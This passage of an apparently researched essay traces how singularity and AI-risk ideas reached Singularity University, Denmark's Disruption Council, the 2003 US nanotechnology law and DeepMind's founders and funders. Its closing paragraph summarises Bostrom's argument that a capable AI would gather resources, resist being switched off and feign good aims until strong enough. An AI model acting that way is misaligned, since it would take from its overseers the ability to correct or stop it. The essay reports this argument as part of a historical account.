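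The school's timetable lists 23 sample sessions from its latest class, five of them mainly about AI, judging by their descriptions. One of the five, Nell Watson's "Ethics and Safety for an Exponential Age", comes close to alignment risk, covering human oversight and safety measures "as AI systems grow more powerful and autonomous". In a workshop the next day, participants build an AI and compare what they intended with what they got. The exercise illustrates unintended behaviour, but its description does not mention AI systems too capable for people to correct.

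Thus at most two of the 23 sessions (about 9%) deal with alignment. Blockchain and the future of food have one session each. The list of early speakers for October 2026 shows a similar emphasis. Six of the twelve list AI among their subjects and three list ethics, but none lists AI safety or catastrophic risk.

This neglect had more to do with the school's time horizon than with any settled opposition to safety work, since courses that stopped short of superintelligence had little reason to discuss how it might go wrong. Danaylov complained that the school looked only five to fifteen years ahead "at the most". For a class in 2015, that meant 2030 at the latest, more than a decade before the date Kurzweil predicted for the merger of humans and AI. Salim Ismail, the school's founding executive director, often told audiences that the school was not really about the singularity, even though students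 received a free copy of Kurzweil's book.

Singularity University's chief impact officer, Emeline Paat-Dahlstrom, said in an interview with Peneva (2017), in *Innovation Explorer 2017 Blitz Sessions*, that the school's twelve "Global Grand Challenges" included "mitigating existential risks", or threats to humanity's survival. That phrase covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. The school's timetable is a better guide to what students learned than its mission statement.

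### Google's money and Bloomberg's reports

Google was among the school's founding sponsors and gave it $1.5 million a year. The organisation began as a nonprofit and in 2013 became a benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to a social purpose. Danaylov predicted in 2015 that its owners would eventually sell it, "most likely" to Google, but Google ended its funding in 2017.

In February 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Singularity University had lost Google's funding and suggested that 14 employees had lost their jobs as a result. AVNetwork's *Silicon Valley’s Singularity University Has Some Serious Reality Problems* reproduces the article's headline and opening. The company replied within days, and *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (Nail, 2018) gives a different order of events. According to the commentary, the school had decided months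 earlier to postpone and redesign its Global Solutions Program, a course for aspiring founders, which left the 14 employees without work. Google then reduced its contribution to the programme because it was not running, but reaffirmed its support for another of the school's initiatives.

Settling who moved first would require Google's own explanation. In both versions, Google gave less and 14 people left. The programme aimed at solving humanity's great problems had stopped, but the courses and summits for executives continued.

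Bloomberg had also reported allegations of sexual assault, embezzlement and discrimination. Nail responded to the accusations generally rather than one by one, saying that many concerned an earlier organisation and people who had since left, and that outside audits had repeatedly found the school's employment practices compliant.

Investors still backed the school, which announced a $32 million funding round in 2018. Nail told Bloomberg in his reply that a new group of investors had joined that month. But in November 2019 the executive chairman, Erik Anderson, told the faculty that Nail was leaving and that the company would cut staff. A person familiar with the plans said about 60 jobs would go, according to the extract from Bloomberg's report in Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits*. The company declined to give a number. Many of those affected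 heard the news while attending one of its summits in Athens. Nail later returned as a speaker and is on the speaker list for October 2026.

### Denmark's Disruption Council

Denmark is the best place to trace the school's ideas into a government. Local organisers were already boasting of more alumni per head than any other country when a volunteer chapter opened in Copenhagen, Nordic Startup News reported. In February 2017 the foreign minister, Anders Samuelsen, visited Silicon Valley and made the school "the first item on my agenda". On 1 March, *Singularity University opening organisation in Denmark* (Wenande, 2017) reported that the school planned a 5,000-square-metre hub in Copenhagen.

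Samuelsen welcomed the plan in Invest in Denmark's *Singularity University establishes new organisation in Denmark*, praising the school for bridging "the gap between global challenges and technological solutions". Two state bodies, Invest in Denmark and the Danish innovation centre in Silicon Valley, were helping to set up the branch. This government support is documented, but it is little evidence of whether ministers believed in exponential technology. Invest in Denmark exists to attract foreign organisations, and a foreign minister who welcomes one has good reason to praise it.

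The same announcement stated that Nail had "recently participated in the Danish government's Disruption Council", an advisory body of ministers, executives, union leaders and academics meant to prepare the country for technological change. The dates make it difficult to claim that the school influenced the Council through Nail. Thormann (2017), in official slides, dates the promise of a Council to November 2016, three months before Samuelsen's trip. CPH Post's *Danish PM launches ‘disruption committee’ initiative* (2017) reported that the prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, launched it only on 1 May 2017. Nail could not have attended a meeting by March, though there may well have been a preparatory event.

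The Council (Disruptionrådet in Danish) listed no speakers from the school for its first meeting. Those it listed were a macroeconomist, a former adviser to the British prime minister David Cameron, the head of Denmark's digitisation agency and the chairman of a panel on digital growth. The Council's 40 members included the heads of Maersk and Microsoft Denmark, several union presidents and a comedian, but nobody from the school. The Danish Government's founding paper, *Forlæns ind i fremtiden* (2017) ("Forwards into the Future"), took its definition of disruption from the Harvard professor Clayton Christensen and its figures on automation from the OECD and the consultancy McKinsey.

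Parts of that paper would still have sounded familiar to a graduate of the Executive Program. It lists ten technologies, among them AI, robots, 3D printing, blockchain and quantum computing, and anticipates computers that diagnose disease better than doctors. By 2017, however, such lists were common in business writing. The paper also places the new technologies in a long series that includes the steam engine and the combine harvester, and it quotes Heraclitus on the constancy of change, whereas an exponential-technology course teaches people to distrust such reassurance from history.

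The Council heard the exponential argument from someone else, the futurist Gerd Leonhard. He spoke for half an hour at its second meeting, in June 2017, under the title "Exponential transformation ahead", according to the programme from Disruptionrådet (2017). Danish specialists then gave short talks on AI, big data, blockchain and robots. Leonhard's appearance weakens the case for the school in one respect, since the government could find the same message elsewhere. It also makes the Council a useful test of the message itself, because ministers and members spent the next twenty months deciding what to recommend.

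The council's later guests came mostly from established institutions. The OECD's chief economist and a policy manager from Uber spoke at the third meeting (Disruptionrådet, 2017). McKinsey presented an analysis of future skills at the fourth (Disruptionrådet, 2017), an OECD director discussed free trade at the sixth (Disruptionrådet, 2018), and the Nobel laureate Christopher Pissarides spoke on the future of work at the ninth (Disruptionrådet, 2019).

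The Danish Government published the results in *Prepared for the future of work* (February 2019). The Council and ministers agreed on 15 objectives, such as better basic schooling, more lifelong learning and easier access to venture capital. They acknowledged that these were "not necessarily new" and concluded that technological change would not require Denmark "to move in a whole new direction". Their joint chapter does not mention the school, exponential technology or superintelligence.

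The assumptions behind the figures reveal more than the missing words. McKinsey counted only "technology that is already known today" when it estimated how many working hours machines could take over. The ministry's chart projects education levels to 2049 by extending past trends in how Danes study, with no adjustment for AI. Diamandis had told his executives that AI would soon make teachers and universities unnecessary. But Danish ministers expected the number of people with higher education to grow by about 40% by 2040, and they gave bachelor's graduates longer to return for a master's degree.

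Ministers also agreed to spend 2.3 billion kroner over four years on vocational education, aiming to get 30% of school leavers into such training by 2025. A government that expected every core business to go to zero would be unlikely to start there. Judging by the policy, the Danish government heard the exponential argument but changed its plans little. A document that unions, employers and eight ministers all had to accept was bound to be cautious, though, and individual members may privately have believed more of what Leonhard told them.

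The Council's own influence is also hard to judge. Disruptionrådet (2018) credits its discussions with leading to a government strategy for the sharing economy in October 2017. But according to the programme for that month's meeting, ministers planned to present the strategy to the press in the morning, several hours before members were due to debate it. The ministers may have consulted members earlier. If they did not, even a futurist who had persuaded the whole Council would have had no effect on that policy.

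The Danish branch grew for a while. In October 2017 it held a two-day summit at the Copenhagen Opera House, which Singularity University (2017) advertised as the first in the city. It later took the name SingularityU Nordic and occupied a campus of more than 7,000 square metres, according to *Laila Pawlak*, Bizcommunity's profile of its chief executive. Its later history is unclear. Co-founder Kris Østergaard now heads research and publishing at the Rehumanize Institute, and Singularity University still offers him as a speaker.

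### Officials in Switzerland and the United States

In November 2016, Switzerland's science and innovation council invited Vivek Wadhwa, who had once led Singularity University's faculty, to a plenary meeting to explain how disruptive technologies affect economies and societies. SSIC (2018) published a summary of his speech in a study on the subject. The council introduced Wadhwa as a professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, so a search of Swiss records for the school's name would miss the connection. The invitation establishes contact with official advisers, but not with the ministers they advise.

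American officials encountered the school in Washington and in its own classrooms. In May 2013 Ismail and a colleague, David Roberts, led a discussion at a Washington think tank. Judging by the title of the summary, Atlantic Council's *Disruptive Technologies Prompt Concerns About Privacy, Unemployment* (2013), the participants came away worried about privacy and unemployment, not loss of control over AI. Frank Morelli, a US Navy vice-admiral who worked on procurement, took a course. In a testimonial in SingularityU Canada's *The Lab*, Morelli calls it "refreshing" and says it gives "quite a bit of motivation to go back". A new view of technology could have greatly affected Morelli's procurement work, but the testimonial mentions no purchase, budget or programme that changed.

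### Did attendance change a decision?

The school's own figures suggest that the teaching had an effect. It reports that more than 80% of Executive Program attendees could apply what they had learned to their organisations, and that more than 92% felt a positive effect on their personal or professional development. It does not say how many people answered, how long after the course they did so, or what they changed. Being able to apply the material is also a weak measure, since an executive could meet it by repeating a slide at a staff meeting. Attendees also had a motive to think the week worthwhile, having just spent $15,900 or persuaded an employer to spend it.

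There is clearer evidence of the school's influence on two people. Wadhwa (2010) describes in *Maybe There is Hope for Silicon Valley (and the World) After All* having doubted whether Silicon Valley could think big enough to solve global problems, until a few hours at the school changed that. Wadhwa recorded this change of belief within days, in October 2010, but it concerned the ambition of entrepreneurs, not the future of AI. High recounts in *Rob Nail, Chief Executive Officer of Singularity University* that Nail had sold a robotics company and considered himself retired when he took one of the first executive courses. Nail went on to run the school for eight years.

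Both men ended up working for the school, so their stories show that the teaching could win recruits. Showing that it changed institutions' decisions would take a different kind of evidence, such as a bank that moved money into AI after sending its directors to California, or a ministry that rewrote a budget. Nail's main example of corporate innovation for RBC's audience was the hardware chain Lowe's, where a small team built a shop-floor robot with little support from anyone except the chief executive. He presented it as a lesson in protecting strange ideas and did not claim that a course had inspired the project.

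No published study appears to show that attending the school changed a decision about AI in a company or a government. A researcher could use the school's admissions records to look for such an effect, comparing the later careers and investments of the 40 applicants it admitted in 2009 with those of the well over a thousand it turned away. Since the school presumably chose the most promising people, the comparison would have to focus on applicants who were narrowly admitted or narrowly rejected.

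## Futurist testimony and its traces in laws and government reports

Singularity University left few public records of what its pupils did next, but the United States Congress publishes its drafts, testimony and amendments, which readers can use to trace one futurist idea almost word by word into a federal law. On 9 April 2003, Ray Kurzweil and Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, testified about nanotechnology to the science committee of the House of Representatives. The bill then before the committee did not mention AI. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which became law that December, requires a federal research programme to consider the use of nanotechnology "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

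That bill was mainly about research money. The committee's Republican chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, and the Democrat Mike Honda had introduced it in February, and they called the hearing to discuss how nanotechnology might affect society. A briefing for members, printed in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), explains why the subject seemed urgent. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, had warned in *Wired* magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could endanger the human species. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about swarms of intelligent microscopic robots, then brought the fear to a much larger audience. Joy's essay opens with a conversation with Kurzweil, who had therefore helped to prompt the concern on which the committee was now seeking his advice.

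### What Kurzweil and Peterson said about danger

Kurzweil told the committee that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per decade in each dimension, so most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. His written statement used his law of accelerating returns to connect this with AI. He expected Moore's Law to run out before 2020 and three-dimensional molecular circuits, probably made from carbon nanotubes, to take over. He predicted that in the 2020s computers would have more capacity than the human brain, and scientists would be finishing their work on how the brain's "software" operates. By his reasoning, funding nanotechnology also meant funding superhuman AI. The nanotube computers did not arrive on schedule, and the AI systems of the 2020s run on silicon chips.

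At the hearing, Kurzweil stressed the danger of self-replication. A single microscopic device is useless, so manufacturers would need to make trillions of them, and machines that copy themselves might not stop. He thought engineering rules could prevent accidents, but he worried more about deliberate misuse. He was reassured that defenders had held computer viruses to "a nuisance level" in an industry with almost no regulation, and he argued that society would fight a deadly threat much harder.

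One weakness of the comparison is that programmers learned to stop viruses by repairing the damage from thousands of attacks, and a defence that improves this way is no help against a first attack that nobody survives. Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the panel's sharpest critic, objected that computer viruses stay inside computers, whereas the products of nanotechnology would enter people's bodies and the natural world.

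Joy had called for researchers to give up the most dangerous fields. Kurzweil replied that nanotechnology was hundreds of separate projects and that stopping them all would take a totalitarian government. He argued that work would continue underground, leaving the expertise with the least responsible people. In his written statement, he quoted Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, and agreed with him on one point, that the benefits and risks of modern technology are too entangled to separate.

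But Kurzweil also advocated "fine-grained relinquishment", meaning that scientists would give up specific projects without abandoning the whole field. He told members that nobody should put the genomes of the ten worst pathogens on the internet or fund work to make common flu viruses more destructive, and that regulation had a role in preventing such things. He also endorsed a Foresight Institute guideline against building machines that can replicate in a natural environment. None of the examples in his spoken testimony concerned AI, although he expected it to overtake people within a generation.

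Peterson wanted members to distinguish the fine particles already in sunscreens from molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would assemble large products with every atom in its planned place. She listed serious dangers, including new weapons and total surveillance, but argued against delay. She said that if law-abiding countries held back, others would take the lead, and that failing to develop the technology "would amount to unilateral disarmament". Peterson combined this race message with an argument about safety. A project begun soon would have to be large, so inspectors could watch it, but if countries waited, better tools would let small groups do the same work out of sight. She thought a concentrated effort might succeed in ten to fifteen years.

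Her only request was that Congress have proponents and critics of molecular manufacturing present their cases to a group of unbiased physicists, because scientists disagreed about whether the technology was possible at all.

### Winner's dissent

Kurzweil had called these technologies inevitable and Peterson had called them inexorable. Winner objected to the word "inevitable" because, he argued, it implies that people who have only just heard about a change "have no legitimate role in the negotiations". He gave the example of nuclear power, an industry that experts in government, business and the military planned among themselves while saying little in public about its costs, safety or waste. When those problems came out in the 1970s and 1980s, public support collapsed and Americans stopped building reactors.

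The example shows that a country can abandon a technology its experts consider unstoppable. It is weaker evidence against the futurists' argument about competition, because other countries kept building reactors after the Americans stopped. Winner's larger complaint was about who decides. He doubted that taxpayers, if asked, would want to fund research into a "race of posthumans," and he proposed that Congress ask them by convening panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much like juries. Professional ethicists, in his experience, "rarely say 'no,'" so he did not want the money to go only to them.

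### Brad Sherman's question

Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, brought superhuman intelligence into the discussion. He called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe". He said less than ten years had passed between Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about nuclear explosions and the need for a system to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. He wondered whether the next intelligence would be humanity's child or its competitor. With his time already up, he asked each witness to shout out how many years nanotechnology would take to produce an intelligence greater than any human's. He advised them to choose a number so large that nobody would hold them to it.

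| Witness | Background | Answer | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Inventor and author on AI | 26 years | 2029 |
| Vicki Colvin | Chemist at Rice University | 45 years | 2048 |
| Langdon Winner | Political theorist | "I hope never" | None |
| Christine Peterson | President of the Foresight Institute | 25 to 30 years | 2028 to 2033 |

Winner added that the public would be "profoundly distressed" to learn that scientists were working towards a successor to the human species. Kurzweil answered that there would be no successor species. People with Parkinson's disease already had computers in their brains, he said, and technology would keep extending human abilities in the same way. He made the prospect sound like medicine and did not address what would happen if the more intelligent machines were separate from people and had different aims.

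Two remarks in this exchange affect how much credit the testimony deserves. Peterson expressed surprise that the question had come up there. Before asking it, Sherman told Kurzweil that he believed Kurzweil had written that researchers would reach the goal in roughly thirty years by reverse-engineering the brain. Sherman had therefore come across Kurzweil's forecast before the hearing. His main argument for taking it seriously, the comparison with nuclear weapons, appears in neither futurist's opening remarks. He was already concerned when he arrived, and the hearing gave him an occasion to raise the issue with expert witnesses.

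### How the clause got into the bill

The committee met to amend the bill on 1 May. According to the House Committee on Science's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), Sherman offered an amendment stating that research on "societal and ethical concerns" should cover environmental harm and the possible development of non-human intelligence. The committee accepted it by voice vote, which does not record how each member voted. Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003) also named Sherman as the amendment's sponsor and described the bill as "festooned" with new initiatives.

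Another of Sherman's successful amendments ordered a study of whether safe nanotechnology would need standards or guidelines. It listed seven topics: self-replicating machines, their release in natural environments, the distribution of molecular manufacturing, encryption, defensive technologies, "human brain extenders" and artificial intelligence. The list closely follows Kurzweil's written statement, which reproduced the Foresight Institute's guidelines to stop self-replicating machines from multiplying in natural environments, limit the distribution of molecular manufacturing and encrypt the codes that machines need to copy themselves. The statement also had a section on "defensive technologies".

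Any worried reader of *Prey* might have thought of self-replicating machines, but encryption is a less obvious concern. Given the other items on the list, it seems to refer to the encrypted copying codes in the Foresight guidelines, though it could also refer to the power of future computers to break codes. Sherman or his staff may have taken the list directly from the institute rather than from Kurzweil's statement. In either case, the futurists appear to have supplied the agenda for an official study.

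Congress also took up ideas from other witnesses. David Wu, an Oregon Democrat, secured the feasibility study that Peterson had requested. The environmental half of Sherman's first amendment matched a plea from Colvin, who had warned that agencies would read "societal impact" to mean social science and forget about toxic particles. Even Winner had some success. The committee voted down an amendment to create citizens' panels, but Winner's *Citizens panels and the nanotechnology bill in Congress* reports that the full House adopted a version of the idea six days later. It was evidently easy to get an idea into the bill in the spring of 2003, so the inclusion of the futurists' ideas is weak evidence that the committee believed their forecasts.

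Funding was a better test of how seriously members took these concerns. Sherman and Chris Bell, a Democrat from Houston, proposed reserving at least 5% of the programme's funds for research on its social and ethical effects. The House bill authorised $2.36 billion over three years, so 5% would have been about $118 million. Bell pointed out that the government's existing nanotechnology initiative had planned to spend more than 5% on such work in 2001 but had spent less than half the planned amount. Its target had since fallen to 2.2%.

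The debate appears in the House Committee on Science's *Compilation of Markups* (2004). Sherman asked whether it would have been wise to think about a treaty on nuclear proliferation before anyone built nuclear weapons, and said the new technology was just as explosive. He also said that the definition of a human being might change "in the next generation or two". Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, objected that the money could go towards a cure for cancer and that the amendment would certify a "social elite" to make judgements that voters had elected Congress to make. Boehlert supported the research but thought a fixed percentage was arbitrary. Brian Baird, a Democrat and a social scientist, agreed with Boehlert, arguing that spending a given sum does not guarantee an answer. The amendment failed on another voice vote.

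Members would not reserve money for the question but were willing to mention it. The House Committee on Science's February draft does not mention AI, while its revised text from May does, and the committee names Sherman as the person responsible for the change. This makes his influence on the wording very clear. Similar before-and-after evidence is missing for Singularity University's courses. Kurzweil's influence on the text is less direct. Sherman knew Kurzweil's forecast and seems to have used his list, but might have reached the same worry through Joy's essay.

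### What the clause did

The version that the U.S. House passed in May referred to "the possible development of nonhuman intelligence", which could include machines of quite limited intelligence. By the autumn, the wording had changed to specify AI that exceeds human capacity, alongside the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence. The Senate approved this final text on 18 November and the House on 20 November, and it became law on 3 December.

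In law the clause is an example inside a list. The programme must ensure that "ethical, legal, environmental, and other appropriate societal concerns" receive consideration, and superhuman AI is one of the concerns that the list includes. The Act names four means of doing this:

- a research programme on such concerns;
- related activities at the new nanotechnology centres;
- closer links between this research and laboratory work;
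- public discussions, such as citizens' panels.

The act authorises about $3.7 billion over four years but reserves none of it for questions about AI. Officials must report their total spending on societal concerns each year, but not the share that goes to AI, so they could probably satisfy the clause with a single workshop.

The clause is also narrower than it first appears. It covers the use of nanotechnology to develop superhuman AI. It would not cover a laboratory that pursued the same goal with better software on ordinary computers, which is closer to how AI has advanced.

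Section 5 of the Act had more force because it required a report. It ordered the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences, to study whether responsible development would need standards, guidelines or strategies. Congress kept six of Sherman's seven topics, including AI, but changed the feasibility study that Peterson had wanted. The House had asked whether "molecular manufacturing" was feasible and, if it was, requested a timetable and a research plan. Congress instead asked about "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine placing them. Colvin had told the April hearing that chemists quite often see molecules copy themselves, so on one reading the new question had already been answered.

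The National Research Council's 2006 report, *A Matter of Size*, did examine the kind of manufacturing that Peterson had in mind, despite the change of wording. It concluded that theorists could make calculations about such systems but that nobody could reliably predict their speed, error rates or efficiency, and it recommended funding experiments to test the theory. The report neither endorsed the idea, as the Foresight Institute had hoped, nor refuted it, as many chemists had expected. Its discussion of responsible development concentrated on health, safety and the environment, and no federal standard for superhuman AI followed.

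### From the hearing to Sherman's later bill

The clause had little effect on the government, but Sherman returned to the subject in 2007. In a speech on superhuman intelligence, he cited the 2003 hearing and claimed that experts had reached a consensus. The transcript only partly supports him. Three of the four witnesses named dates, all between 2028 and 2048, but the two closest answers came from the two futurists, and Kurzweil was the only witness known for work in AI. Colvin's date makes the agreement look broader than it was, because later in the hearing she said that she had no crystal ball, called technology forecasting "a dangerous game" and thought such distant possibilities were hard to study accurately. The fourth witness, Winner, made no forecast.

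Sherman's polling method was also very odd. He asked for instant answers, told the witnesses to protect themselves by guessing high, and promised that everyone would forget what they said within ten years. He cited the replies himself four years later.

Other members had overstated the witnesses' agreement before him. During the debate in May 2003, Bell told colleagues that the witnesses had "unanimously recommended" setting aside 5% for social and ethical research. But Kurzweil had suggested 3 to 5%, Colvin had endorsed Boehlert's figure of 5%, and Winner and Peterson had given no number. When Ralph Hall, the committee's senior Democrat, repeated the claim later in the debate, Boehlert replied that only a couple of witnesses had suggested the figure.

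Sherman later wrote a bill on AI "ambition" in consultation with MIRI's Nate Soares. His use of the word goes back to the 2003 hearing, when he summarised Kurzweil's view of human evolution by saying that any "self-aware and ambitious, exploring entity" would count as human. Kurzweil welcomed the prospect of such an entity, but someone with Soares's views would see an ambitious machine as dangerous. Sherman became interested in the idea through the optimists' forecasts and then asked the pessimists what to do, so the bill is not evidence of either group's influence alone.

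Sherman's case also shows that an idea can go unused in a legislature for a long time and still be taken up when it becomes relevant, if one member remembers it. He was already comparing superhuman intelligence with nuclear weapons when most of his colleagues were discussing sunscreen and genetically modified maize.

### How official reports handled the idea

Other government documents from these years discussed similar predictions, mostly in milder form. *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a 2002 report sponsored by the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce, proposed combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. Its editors, Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, suggested that the century might end in world peace and universal prosperity, but they centred this future on improved humans rather than machines that surpass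 them. Kurzweil took the same position when he answered Winner a year later. Officials can defend it more easily because voters who dread a successor species may still want improvements to themselves, such as a better memory.

The Joint Economic Committee of Congress came closest to adopting the futurists' language. Its 2007 study, *Nanotechnology: The Future Is Coming Sooner Than You Think*, used Roco's scheme of four stages in the field's development, ending around 2020. It listed "The Singularity (2020 and beyond)" as a possible fifth stage and cited Kurzweil. The study attributed the prediction to "some observers" and set out the assumptions behind it, including that AI would one day make discoveries too complex for people. It argued that nanotechnology would matter enormously whether or not the reader believed in a singularity.

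The study also made a mathematical mistake in explaining the singularity, stating that every exponential curve eventually reaches a point of almost infinite growth. An exponential curve doubles at a constant pace and never reaches such a point. A curve becomes infinite on a definite date only if its doubling time keeps shrinking, which is a much stronger assumption about technology. Readers in Congress thus received the futurists' conclusion without the assumption it depends on. The practical consequences were small because the Joint Economic Committee studies the economy and cannot write legislation.

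In October 2016 the White House's National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report described the idea of an intelligence explosion accurately and acknowledged the fear that people would lose control of AI, but concluded that such concerns should have little effect on current policy. The council accepted what it took to be the consensus among experts in industry, that AI with general human abilities was at least decades away. It also argued that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified, which were to address the safety and security problems of existing systems and fund long-term research.

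That second argument appealingly spares officials from deciding who is right about the future, but only for policies that are worth having in both cases. Better testing of AI systems is probably one, but a limit on how powerful a system companies may build is not. Such a limit would be a serious mistake if superhuman AI were a century away and might be essential if it were ten years away. The council was therefore still relying on its forecast when it set aside the question of a limit.

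The European Parliament softened a draft warning about AI before adopting it. In May 2016, Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, drafted a report on legal rules for robots. It warned that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades and that, without preparation, this could threaten humanity's control over its own destiny and even its survival. The corresponding passage in the resolution that Parliament adopted in February 2017 says only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. The non-binding resolution asked the European Commission to propose laws, chiefly on who should pay when a robot causes harm.

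Delvaux's first draft reads more like the work of a safety advocate than of Kurzweil, and by 2016 it could have drawn on many sources. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been out for two years, and newspapers around the world had reported warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. A researcher can trace the idea from a witness's statement to a particular member's amendment in 2003, but by 2016 too many people were repeating it for the wording alone to identify where a politician had heard it.

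## How singularity circles reached the founders of AI companies

Most founders of the leading AI companies encountered the fear of superhuman AI through a few people who knew one another. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the London AI company DeepMind, warned Elon Musk about the danger around 2012. Hassabis had met his first big investor, Peter Thiel, through Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute. Musk then helped start OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind, and a group that left OpenAI started Anthropic. These companies are now competing to build the kind of machine that their founders had described as dangerous.

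### Thiel and the Singularity Summits

The first Singularity Summit, held at Stanford University on 13 May 2006, had speakers from the founding circle of every major futurist organisation. Yudkowsky (2006) announced it on a mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. Kurzweil gave the keynote, and Nick Bostrom, Max More, Eric Drexler, Christine Peterson and Yudkowsky spoke. Thiel gave a talk, moderated the event with the institute's executive director and co-sponsored it through his hedge fund. The programme also included Sebastian Thrun, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, and the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, so people with theories about superhuman AI spoke alongside people who could build or fund it.

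The programme covered the dangers of advanced AI from the first year. The organisers gave each speaker a question that year. They asked Kurzweil whether the singularity would come gradually or rapidly, and how humans would stay in control. Yudkowsky's question was how to shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit.

*DeepMind and Google*, an article on DeepMind's relations with its owner, reports that Thiel spoke about the singularity at the 2009 Summit. He said his biggest fear was that it would take too long, rather than a robot uprising, since the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. Thiel's foundation has given MIRI $1,627,000, according to the institute's *Top Contributors*, which now lists the foundation among past donors.

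Thiel later told the Oxford Union that he had lost interest in the institute, which he remembered as "accelerationist utopian", because by 2015 it seemed to have moved "from transhumanism to Luddite". *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes the passage. But Yudkowsky had changed his mind about the danger of AI in 2002–03, at least two years before Thiel matched donations to the institute. Thiel either missed the change or liked the rest of the programme enough to overlook it. His money is good evidence that he was in contact with the institute and supported it, but it does not show that he shared its fear.

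### How DeepMind found its money

Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, is the clearest case of a futurist book changing a career. Legg was a software engineer when he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and concluded that human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He told TIME that he has not changed his mind since. He took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university, and in 2003 he began a doctorate at IDSIA in Switzerland, with a thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence".

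Legg's story meets the tests of contact, belief and action better than any testimonial from Singularity University. His doctorate is on record, as is a 2011 interview in which he gave the same date. The account of the book's influence depends on his memory of events two decades earlier, and a programmer with his interests might have gone into AI without it. Still, he gives a specific reason for a specific decision, which took years of work to carry out.

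Legg met Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, told Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* that they met at a lecture on safety. Legg and Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do practically any mental task a human can.

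Two separately researched accounts agree that Yudkowsky connected Hassabis with Thiel, who invested in his company, but they differ on the setting. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, and that Hassabis went to a cocktail party at Thiel's house in San Francisco after preparing for the meeting for a year, planning to win him over by talking about chess. In Mallaby's biography, as retold in the essay *Book Review*, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel.

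Thiel and his venture capital firm put in £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. When Google bought the company in January 2014, the early investors made a 5,000% return. On £1.4 million, that is a gain of about £70 million, roughly 70 times the total that Thiel's foundation has given the institute that made the introduction.

Thiel's reasons were not purely ideological. According to *Book review*, another essay on Mallaby's biography, he was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else would have backed it. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. That decision fits an investor looking for bargains better than a believer who feared that the singularity would come too late.

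Even so, the introduction to Thiel probably made a difference to DeepMind. Few people were interested in AI in 2010, after half a century of research had produced nothing close to a human brain. A company that promised to build one, with no product and no date, had very few investors to approach. Hassabis spent a year preparing for one party, which suggests he didn't have many other investors to turn to. Without Thiel, DeepMind might have started later or smaller, or perhaps not at all.

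The AI boom also had causes outside the singularity movement. In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two students published a neural network that recognised everyday objects with surprising accuracy. After the Chinese company Baidu offered them $12 million, Hinton held an auction for the three of them, which Google won at $44 million. Hinton had no part in the singularity movement, and Legg says Hinton considered his forecast "pretty crazy" until 2023. The auction that persuaded large companies to pay very large sums for AI researchers therefore owed nothing to belief in a singularity. It also helped to end DeepMind's independence, because Hassabis decided that a small company could no longer compete for staff.

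### What DeepMind's founders asked for

Hassabis and his colleagues would sell DeepMind only if nobody could use its technology for military purposes and an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversaw its AGI. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders more money but would not accept these conditions, so they sold to Google. Giving up the extra money is better evidence of sincere concern than any speech.

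The conditions were weaker than they sounded. The board first met on 14 August 2015, nineteen months after the sale, in a conference room at SpaceX just outside Musk's office. Google now owned the whole company. Because the board didn't control the budget or the staff, it could advise Google to stop but couldn't make it do so.

Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that he saw no contradiction in fearing AI and building it. "The goal is to mitigate the downsides," he said, not to eliminate or pause such technologies. In job interviews, Legg would bring up how soon AGI might come and what risks it posed, partly to see whether candidates could bear to think about it. He also led DeepMind's research on AGI safety. DeepMind's founders had taken both the ambition to build AGI and the reasons to worry about it from the same circle.

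### Musk, Altman and *Superintelligence*

Musk met Hassabis at a conference organised by Thiel's investment fund, which had also backed SpaceX. Over lunch at SpaceX's rocket factory, Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed the colonists and destroyed them there. Musk was speechless, according to Metz and colleagues, and soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology.

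Musk had been worried about AI for about two years when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. The book is the fullest statement of the safety argument from this period. Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom holds that intelligence alone does not give a machine good aims. Whatever its aim, a very capable machine would have reason to gather resources and prevent people from switching it off, since both would help it succeed. Testing might not reveal the danger, because a machine could pretend to have good aims until it was strong enough to stop.

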